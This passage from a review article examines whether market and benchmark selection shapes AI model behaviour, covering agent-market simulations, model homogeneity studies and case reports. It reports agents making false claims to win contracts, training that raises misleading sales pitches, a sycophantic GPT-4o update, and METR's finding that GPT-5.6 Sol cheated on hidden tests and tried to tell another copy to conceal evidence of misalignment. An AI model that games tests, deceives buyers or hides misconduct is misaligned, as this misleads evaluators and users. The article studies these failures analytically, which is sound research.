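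The copying rule favoured set-ups that earned more than their neighbours, and in large groups this left the whole population with little. This failure differs from that of the silent calculators, since a Selfish assistant may serve its own user well in any given group. The most successful models also varied with the conditions. In the common pool game, Gemini had 84 per cent of users when groups were small but about a fifth when they were large. GPT with the Selfish attitude had 80 per cent in the collective risk game with large groups and 2 per cent in the common pool game with small ones.

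No set-up took over completely, and the design made that almost impossible. Random changes altered two or three set-ups in every generation, so even one that did badly kept reappearing. A share of 1 per cent, such as that of Claude with the Collective attitude in two of the large-group games, may be due more to these random changes than to success. When Willis and colleagues made users more responsive to payoffs, the Collective share generally fell further.

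The attitudes in this experiment were visible instructions, so the results are weak evidence about hidden goals. The same attitude also produced different behaviour depending on the model and the wording. Across every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated 39 per cent of the time, while those of the other two models cooperated 67 or 68 per cent of the time. In the common pool game, the word "collective" led all three models to write strategies that resembled the Selfish set more than the rest of the Collective set. Users who copied the same attitude could therefore end up with assistants that behaved quite differently.

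### Selection by an imperfect test

In these games, payoffs decided which set-ups spread. AI developers often choose models by their test scores instead, and a test can miss what matters. Eicher (2026) studies this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using a numerical simulation without language models. Each simulated model has a collection of "beliefs", each of which is a pair of numbers. One number, the alignment signal, measures how good the belief looks on a test, and the other measures how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good on the test but does harm in the world.

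Models with better test results leave more successors, which inherit their beliefs. The true value has no influence on copying. If ρ is the correlation between signal and value, and both are normally distributed around zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

Before selection, the deceptive share was 25 per cent if signal and value were unrelated and about 10 per cent if their correlation, ρ, was 0.8. In the unrelated case, selection raised the share to about 35 per cent, because the test removed beliefs that looked bad and half of the beliefs that looked good were harmful. With a perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs remained.

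Stricter selection did little to reduce deceptive beliefs. In runs that varied only how strongly test results affected copying, the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19 and 21 per cent, and stricter selection mainly made the population settle faster. When Eicher let some beliefs change at random between generations, strict selection raised average test scores by 38 per cent, but the average true value was slightly below zero and fell a little as selection became stricter.

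Eicher also drew beliefs from three clusters, one benign, one neutral and one deceptive. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average test signal. He reports that when a tenth of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final deceptive share was 32 per cent. This overstates the growth, because the first figure includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the second includes every harmful belief with a good signal. Some beliefs from the neutral cluster also fit that broader definition, and some of these were present from the start.

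Improving the test's ability to detect harm reduced the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points. When Eicher only added new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, the deceptive share did not drop, and the average true value fell. Combining both changes with random changes in beliefs worked best, cutting the deceptive share by about 9 points without lowering test scores.

Much of this follows from the assumption that true value never affects copying, so selection can change true value only through its link with the test signal. The simulation can't show how strong that link is for real models, but it illustrates why the goals claim depends more on a good test than on fierce competition.

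### Agents trained or rewritten to win

A company that loses customers can retrain its agent instead of replacing it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what such training does to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model wrote a pair of sales pitches for a product, campaign statements for a candidate or social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different personalities, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. The competition was between messages from the same model, which remained at the end with altered parameters.

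In sales, the trained Llama won up to 56.3 per cent of comparisons with the untrained version, where 50 per cent would be a tie. Human participants in a separate test preferred its pitches 56.2 per cent of the time. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.4 or 2.6 per cent, depending on the training method. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material.

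On social media, Qwen's success rate rose to 57.5 per cent, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent under the same training method, even though its posts became more popular.

Winning and misleading are less closely linked than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57 per cent, occurred in a version of Qwen that won just 50.1 per cent of its comparisons. Training had made that model less accurate without making it more competitive. El and Zou compare trained models with untrained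 ones, so their results do not show how much of the change would also follow from training on randomly chosen pitches. Pilgrim addressed the same problem in prompts by including a neutral condition.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract and can rewrite their own instructions between sessions. Each has access to its own true costs and abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. In one of the fifty scenarios, the client has 5,000 dollars and 14 days for a website. The junior developer needs 21 days and the senior one charges 6,500 dollars, so neither can honestly promise to meet both demands. After a session, one of the bidders reviews the result and revises its strategy.

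Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Their experiment can't establish this because it has no population and the bidder revises its instructions only once. A test would need a market of mostly deceptive bidders and a few honest ones, with enough rounds of copying to see whether honest bidders became more common.

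Deception was also common before any revision, so an honest bidder would have been unusual from the start. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before revision and in 90 to 98 per cent after. The revised agents had success rates of 20 to 48 per cent, up from 2 to 10 per cent. These gains are hard to interpret, because the published success rates for the two bidders before revision add up to at most 16 per cent, even though the client was supposed to name a winner every time.

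In a smaller test, Ying and colleagues told some agents to revise their strategies honestly and others to use deception. Gemini still won every contract under the honest guidance. In new scenarios, however, Gemini and Qwen won all their contracts with deceptive strategies, while Qwen won 67 per cent with the honest guidance. The test is a poor one of honesty because GPT-4o, which also served as auditor, counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi under the honest guidance, compared with fewer than four from agents that had revised without guidance.

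### From small populations to markets

Chance has a large influence on populations this small. By a rule of thumb from population genetics, selection among twenty agents does not act reliably on disadvantages below about 5 per cent. Pilgrim's market with fines replaced only about 19 agents in a run, so its population turned over roughly once. This removed agents with a disastrous habit, but a small flaw could easily have survived. Real markets can have thousands of agent set-ups but only a handful of leading models, and no experiment here compares populations of these two sizes.

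The competitors were also more alike than the designs that people worry about. Pilgrim's agents were one model with different prompts, all descended from the same two-sentence instruction. None of the experiments put a recurrent network among transformers, or an agent with a concealed goal among agents without one. They provide evidence about unusual behaviour but little about architecture, and their only evidence about goals comes from Willis's open instructions and Eicher's invented numbers.

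Most of the simulated buyers wanted the same thing, or a majority vote decided for them, which leaves out the niches where an unusual product can survive. Willis and colleagues note that their users have no brand loyalty and pay nothing to switch. Loyalty and switching costs would protect a poor product for a while. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their auction may not capture long-term reputation, which could hurt a bidder who promises to finish in 14 days and takes 21. El and Zou point out that American consumer law could treat an invented product feature as deceptive, but their simulation includes no court or regulator.

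The price rule in Pilgrim's markets also stayed fixed for all 25 rounds. A company that bought answers from the silent calculators would probably soon find that nine in ten were wrong and stop paying for them. The market that charged only for tokens would then come to resemble the one with fines. How soon this happens depends on how easily buyers can check the work. Arithmetic is easy to check, but a buyer of legal or medical advice might keep paying for wrong answers for years.

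## Observation of released models: are they growing alike, and why

Observers of real markets can see only which models people can still use and how similar those models are, whereas an experimenter can remove bankrupt agents and record the date. The OECD counted 22 active text models in January 2024 and 453 in April 2026, a twentyfold rise, while the number of developers grew about fivefold.

These totals show that 431 more models entered the market than left it, but not how many left. If 500 models entered, 69 left, but if 2,000 entered, 1,569 left, more than three-quarters of all the models ever offered. The OECD also says that data on market shares are hard to obtain, so some of the 453 may have hardly any users.

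*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) incidentally recorded a few models becoming unavailable. In July 2026, Parikh questioned 44 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. By the autumn, three were no longer available, evidently Hermes 4 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and Granite 4.1 8B, since they were the only models that never answered the questions Parikh had added in the meantime. At that rate, about a quarter of the models would become unavailable in a year.

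Three models left the catalogue, too few to show whether odd behaviour is a handicap. Among them, Hermes 4 70B gave the second most unusual answers of the 105 models that Parikh eventually tested, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked 12th or 13th. Claude 3 Haiku dated from early 2024, so its age may explain its removal, and a model can leave one catalogue and stay on sale elsewhere. Microsoft's Phi-4, which gave the most unusual answers, was still available.

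### Answers to open-ended requests

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models behave alike. The study put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. It used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used those numbers to score the similarity of any two answers. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

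Among the 25 models the main paper covers, the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When a single model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a language and usually a format. Using answers that Jiang's team had collected, they compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8.

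The evidence that each model repeats itself is stronger than the evidence that models repeat one another. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a smaller effect survives because Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8 in similarity even under settings meant to increase variety, but those were pairs of answers from the same model. For different models, the lowest averages in *Artificial Hivemind* are about what two different ideas would score anyway.

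Jiang and colleagues also reported that 1,250 metaphors about time fell into two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river and 13.6 per cent a weaver. The labels also included sculptors, pickpockets and many rarer images. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so they might repeat the image as often as the models do. Neither team could check this against human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

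Parikh avoided embeddings by asking for single words. The 105 models answered 96 requests such as "Name a tree", nearly always eight times each. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees named. For 28 of the 96 requests, one answer accounted for at least 80 per cent of responses. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

For 20 of the categories, psychologists had already recorded the first answers that people gave. The most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' replies but 36 per cent of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where two-thirds of the people named their own country, the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France and Canada.

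The comparison isn't exact, because the people were listing as many examples as they could and Parikh counted only each person's first. They were also American undergraduates from around 2004, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers, widening the gap. This is the strongest evidence that released models behave more alike than people do, although it concerns choices that hardly matter.

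### Mistakes in common

Two accurate models agree on most exam questions simply because both are usually right. If each answers 90 per cent of a test correctly, both would be right on 81 per cent of the questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced CAPA, a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model assigned to each option.

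*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 42 per cent among 349 models on a public leaderboard, compared with 13 per cent for random choice among the wrong answers. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, it was 60 per cent, compared with 33. Random choice is again a low baseline. A well-made test includes wrong answers that tempt people who half know the subject, so human candidates would probably also agree on their mistakes more often than chance.

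The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the larger leaderboard, with other features held equal, models from the same company agreed on their mistakes 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On the smaller one, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. By the study's estimates, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their mistakes about 13.5 points more often than two average models. More accurate models therefore share more of their remaining mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

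Some researchers expected models to grow alike internally as well as in their answers. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks converge on a shared internal model of the world as they improve, even when they are trained on data as different as pictures and text. Kim and colleagues cite two later findings that fit this idea. Jha and colleagues (2025) translated one model's embeddings into another's, and Wolfram and Schein (2025) found consistent internal activity at similar depths in different networks.

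If the hypothesis is right, models would grow alike even without a market. But it explains shared knowledge better than shared mistakes, because learning about the same world wouldn't by itself lead models to choose the same wrong answer to an exam question.

### Change from 2024 to 2026

A single survey can't show whether models are growing more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows five families of open models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), with one release per family in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. It uses 25 measures to compare the models' answers to 279 requests. The table gives a selection.

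| Feature of the answers | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, by embeddings | −10% |
| Use of lists | −40% |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | +10% |
| Length | +32% |
| Range of vocabulary | +78% |
| Closing phrases | +169% |

Distances between models changed measurably on 21 of the 25 measures and grew on 14 of those. Each model also became more repetitive, as the distance between its own answers to the same request shrank on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. Embedding distance between models fell, which is consistent with earlier reports of convergence. But Qiu and colleagues also asked people to rate pairs of answers, and the sentence-by-sentence measure matched the raters' judgements of meaning more closely than embedding distance did. On that measure, the models moved apart.

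Qiu and colleagues caution that model size and architecture also changed between releases. Their sample also includes only families that released a model every year. It therefore leaves out any family that failed along the way, which limits what it can show about whether competition filters out unusual designs.

Parikh scored each model by how rare its answers were among the other models' answers. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave increasingly conventional answers. Claude models did too, until several fifth-generation releases became less conventional again. DeepSeek models moved back and forth. When Parikh compared large models only with large ones and small with small, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. There is no general convergence in these data, and whether models are growing alike depends on the behaviour and the developer.

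### What developers' models keep to themselves

Parikh also found that when a model avoids the most common answer, it usually gives the second most common one, such as mustard instead of ketchup for a condiment. But models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than their overall rates of rare answers would predict. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was a model from the same family, compared with about 43 expected if family made no difference.

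Other studies also found both similarities and differences between models. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports a monoculture across 44 models, but also that developers differ recognisably in how their models maintain their positions. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) used psychological questionnaires and found that the models gave some of the same responses, but each had a stable profile of its own, and models from the same developer could differ.

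Developers differ in how consistent their models are. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared the reasoning models wrote while playing games. The distance between the reasoning of models from different developers was 1.33 times the distance for models from the same developer. Without Anthropic's models, the ratio fell to 1.0, so Anthropic accounted for the whole effect.

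*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) found that developers' averages keep the same relative positions across several unrelated kinds of behaviour, although the individual model explains more of the variation than the developer does. The study treats these patterns as regularities in output and makes no claim about what a model believes. None of the research on similarity between models measures goals, so it can't show whether competition removes alien goals.

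### Family trees on Hugging Face

Many models descend from others, so researchers can study inheritance more directly. Hugging Face is a platform where developers publish models for others to download and modify. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million of its models and linked each model to its parent where the developer had named one. They treated each model's metadata (its licence, languages, task and other tags) as its DNA. They measured how similar two models were by comparing the words in their metadata, giving rare words more weight.

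Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite, since each child would change in its own way. The children must have changed in similar directions.

| Trait | Typical change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 15% of cases, mostly a move from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones |
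| Languages | From many to a few, usually including English |
| Documentation | About half as long, and more often generated automatically |
| Task | Differs in 23% of cases, often a move from basic text processing towards text generation or classification |

Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", meaning steady movement in one direction rather than random change. They suggest that the market and the habits of open-source developers push models this way. The trends could also have a simpler explanation, since fine-tuning software often fills in the documentation automatically, and a developer who labels a model as English may not have removed its ability to use French.

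Laufer and colleagues measure the last term of the Price equation, the change from parent model to descendant, but not the covariance term. Measuring the covariance would require knowing whether permissively licensed models have more descendants than others, which they don't report. Their trends could therefore occur without any selection.

The counts show that developers copy some models far more than others. The trees contain 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and those children form about 120 million pairs of siblings. The average child therefore has more than 1,200 siblings. With so few parents, an odd trait in one of them can spread very widely, even if developers chose that parent for other reasons.

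### Transformers, hybrids and diffusion models

Released models are most alike in their architecture, since nearly all large language models use the transformer. The transformer could be this common without being the best design. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software. Neural networks, for example, made slow progress for decades until researchers ran them on graphics processors built for video games.

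Transformers suit graphics processors because, during training, they can process every word of a passage at once, whereas a traditional recurrent network has to process the words in order. According to the OECD, Nvidia held 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors in 2023, so most developers have chosen architectures under the same constraint. This is a plausible explanation of the past, but nobody can test it by rerunning the 2010s with different chips.

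Recurrent designs have since made a partial return. State-space models also carry a running summary of the text forward, but developers can train them in parallel. Mamba, published in 2023, is the best-known example. Hybrids combine these or similar layers with transformer layers, which give access to the exact earlier words. Hybrids need less memory for long texts than pure transformers do. AI21 Labs released a hybrid called Jamba in March 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and IBM's Granite 4.0 followed in September and October 2025. Qiu and colleagues also cite a 2026 report on Olmo Hybrid.

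The unusual architecture thus survived by joining the dominant one, an example of borrowing across lineages.

Diffusion language models start from masked or scrambled text and improve the whole passage over several steps, instead of producing one token after another. Many of them contain a transformer, so they are unusual more in how they generate text than in their network. Inception Labs sells one, Mercury, mainly on its speed, and Google presented an experimental diffusion version of Gemini in May 2025. Speed may give diffusion models a niche even if slower models write better.

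Companies rarely publish the architecture of their closed models, so outsiders can't tell how many of the OECD's 453 models are hybrids. Sharing an architecture also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Phi-4 is an ordinary transformer, yet it gave the most unusual answers in Parikh's survey. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share mistakes even when their architectures differ.

### Testing four explanations

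The similarity among models could come from market selection, but also from imitation, shared training data or shared tests. The most direct form of imitation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Market selection | Odd models leave sooner than similar rivals | Equal likeness among models that nobody has tried to sell |
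| Imitation and distillation | A follower shares peculiarities with the model it copied | Likeness only in the most obvious answers |
| Shared training data | Likeness appears early, even in traits that nobody rewards | Equal likeness among models trained on different data |
| Shared evaluation | Models agree most on what the tests reward | Complete likeness before any test result affects the model |

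**Shared training data.** Developers first train a base model to predict vast amounts of text, then fine-tune it on sample requests and answers, and later reward it for answers they prefer. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traced repetition through these stages in two open model series. Each model's answers were already very similar to one another after fine-tuning, and the later stages added little repetition.

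To find out whether fine-tuning had caused this, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors demonstrated the format but covered none of the five topics in the test. The model still favoured one image for four of the topics, including a river for time. When they added a single example of the favourite image for each topic, that image's share rose to between 48 and 92 per cent. A single example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect.

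They conclude that fine-tuning can strengthen a preference but not introduce one. Their results are less absolute, since five to seven copies of the implausible time metaphor were enough to make the model use it. A developer can apparently get an unusual behaviour with modest effort.

The experiment explains one model's habits, and Parikh's data link them to other developers' models. Parikh gave base models about six candidate answers in each category, such as favourite tree. The base models ranked the most popular answer among all 105 models first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. These models hadn't yet been trained to hold a conversation, so chatbot users hadn't chosen them for their answers. This is the best evidence against market selection as the main source of the likeness.

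Training data can't be the whole explanation. Parikh calculates that if models merely repeated common words, their favourite answers would make up an average of 12 per cent of the total in each category, but they make up 63 per cent. The models' answers are also much less varied than those of people, who wrote most of the training text. Fine-tuning accounts for a large part of the narrowing. In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, it raised the share of answers that matched the most popular one from 23 to 54 per cent, although part of that rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all.

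Models may have picked up the habit of choosing "serendipity" by copying. The OLMo base model never chose the word in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it did so 14 per cent of the time. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these examples came from an artificial random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. If developers build their fine-tuning data with one another's models, such a habit could spread unintentionally. Jiang and colleagues also mention synthetic data and shared data sources as possible causes of similarity between models.

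Unusual answers that two models share are better evidence of copying than common ones. On the smaller of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, a Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 3,100 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer on all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. Separate training would be very unlikely to produce such a match, so a common origin or an error in the records seems more likely. But when Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared rare answers, no pair stood out after the test accounted for how often each model gave rare answers in general. The test used only 96 categories, so it could easily have missed a pair with a common origin.

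**Shared evaluation** is one explanation that fits the link between accuracy and shared mistakes. Developers often use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues show that such a judge gives credit for a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake, and so inflates the scores of models less accurate than itself. A developer who uses this judge to choose checkpoints is selecting as a breeder does, and will tend to keep those that share the judge's mistakes.

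The evidence from later training stages is mixed. Qiu and colleagues compared two open series, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after fine-tuning and fell to 0.172 after further training on preferred answers. Parikh found little change at that stage in one-word replies, possibly because training on preferences has more effect on longer answers. Both series also come from the Allen Institute for AI, so a common recipe could have made them more alike even if they faced no common test.

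**Market selection.** None of these studies followed a group of models from release to withdrawal, so there is no direct evidence of market selection. Customers are unlikely to have rejected models for naming an elm, but they may have favoured accurate models and so also selected for the shared mistakes that correlate with accuracy. The lasting differences between developers' models suggest that any such filter is weak, at least for behaviour.

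DeepSeek's models show how much a developer can change a model's answers without training a new base model. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3.2's answers were on average about a third as likely as V3-0324's to match those of other models, which made it the third most unusual of the 105 models. DeepSeek's next generation was more conventional again, but nobody has shown that customers were the reason.

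Even a study that followed all 453 of the OECD's models might not show whether the market removes unusual ones. Suppose a tenth of the models behave unusually, and 35 per cent of those disappear within a year, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. That gap would be only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the study could easily fail to detect it. If half the unusual models disappeared instead, the difference would be easy to detect.

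## Case reports: benchmarks, users and developers as filters

Nobody has yet followed a whole set of models in that way, but developers and outside testers have described some cases in enough detail to show who did the selecting and what signal they used. Benchmarks are often the first filter, because developers use the scores to choose among checkpoints and buyers use them to choose among products.

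### A model that cheated on its tests

METR, a research organisation, estimates an AI model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

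This is unusual behaviour, and the scoring rule determines whether it helps or hurts the model.

| How METR treats detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. On that basis, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, by the news site Transformer. Counting cheating as success would make Sol's time horizon more than twenty times as long. METR also calculated a third figure that leaves out the cheating attempts, and considers none of the three robust. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the third figure's interval runs from less than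 two working days to more than five working years.

Counting cheating as failure deters it less than one might expect. Suppose a model solves a task honestly with probability s. Suppose also that cheating always works unless the testers notice, which they do with probability d. Honest work then scores s on average and cheating scores 1 − d, so cheating pays whenever

d < 1 − s.

On a task at the model's time horizon, where s is one half, the testers have to catch at least half of all attempts to cheat so that cheating doesn't raise the model's expected score. On a task that the model would honestly solve only 10 per cent of the time, they have to catch 90 per cent. If they deducted a full point for detected cheating instead of giving zero, catching 45 per cent would be enough on that task. A benchmark that only withholds credit therefore deters cheating least on the hardest tasks, where a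 high score impresses people most.

METR's figures affect selection only through people who rely on them, since METR doesn't decide which models OpenAI keeps. METR itself relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research abilities.

METR also found the overt misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to evade detection. There is some basis for that concern, because the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. Retraining could therefore remove visible cheating but leave hidden cheating in place. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions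 as a result.

### Tests that reject correct code

A benchmark can also penalise unusual behaviour that does no harm. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. It gets credit only if the fix passes all of them.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three experts on each, to remove unfair ones. The new set became a standard measure in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a further review of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers re-examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82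 of them (59.4 per cent).

In 49 of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a math library, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

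Those 49 problems make up 9.8 per cent of the benchmark, so an agent that wrote sound code in its own way could lose nearly ten points on them. By comparison, the best published score had risen by only six points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. A buyer who read the ranking would mistake the agent's unfamiliar style for incompetence.

Models can pass such tests if they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description omitted, and correctly identified the software version that introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had improved in six months.

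To test for memorised text, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each problem. Each model reproduced either the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could vary its questions, the test was a thorough search for memorised text, not a measure of how often memory helps in normal use. But OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

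The benchmark therefore selected partly for agents whose code resembled what human programmers had already written, and partly for agents that had been exposed to that code. Neither trait makes an agent better at new work. The audit covers only problems that were hard for o3, so the other 362 could be sound or could have other faults, such as tests too lenient to catch bad code.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found contamination to be rarer and milder. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its score-tracking page, *SWE-bench Verified*. People corrected this filter only after developers had used it for about a year and a half.

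### Private tests before a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by users' votes. A user enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method then scores each model from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that it let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

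Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the models are equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that submits only one model doesn't get this advantage.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may be due to chance, but a developer that can withdraw the lower score still benefits. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models and so has an interest in the rules. The paper's simulations are less useful than these trials because their reported results are inconsistent.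 One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from twenty.

Private testing makes it easier to experiment with unusual behaviour, since a developer can enter a very odd variant and withdraw it without embarrassment if voters dislike it. But a developer that tests 27 variants and releases one has removed 26 before any customer could choose, based on what voters liked in a short exchange. Voters can judge tone and clarity immediately, but they can also reward a misleading answer, like the audiences in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*.

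Developers also learn from the contests, because those that run their own models can record the requests users send. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of arena data. Increasing the share from zero to 70 per cent raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Training on this data pushes developers towards the same audience's taste, though through learning rather than selection among models.

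The leaderboard also removes models. Its published policy allows it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if newer ones in the same series have replaced it, or if enough competitors offer something better at the same price or less. This is close to a written rule for market selection. But Singh and colleagues found that the organisers had almost stopped showing users 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Some of the 205 didn't meet the published criteria for retirement, and the practice affected openly published models far more than closed ones. Treating all these removals as the result of votes would therefore greatly overestimate the effect of competition.

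### Complaints, protests and goblins

Users can influence a released model by protesting as well as by voting. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and made it so sycophantic that it soon reversed the update. When OpenAI removed the model altogether that August, users protested and OpenAI brought it back, though it later retired the model. Users' objections can therefore protect a model as well as remove a behaviour, but OpenAI made the decision in each case. A protest shows how strongly some customers feel, but not how many would have left, and it can't force the owner of a closed model to keep it available.

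OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a fuller account of a less serious oddity. The company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and while OpenAI was checking it for verbal habits, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. The increase didn't seem alarming at first. Mentions rose further after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

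ChatGPT then offered several personalities, one of them called "Nerdy". It produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. During training, the company had used a reward signal to encourage this playful style. Staff compared answers to the same problems and found that the signal tended to score those with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined.

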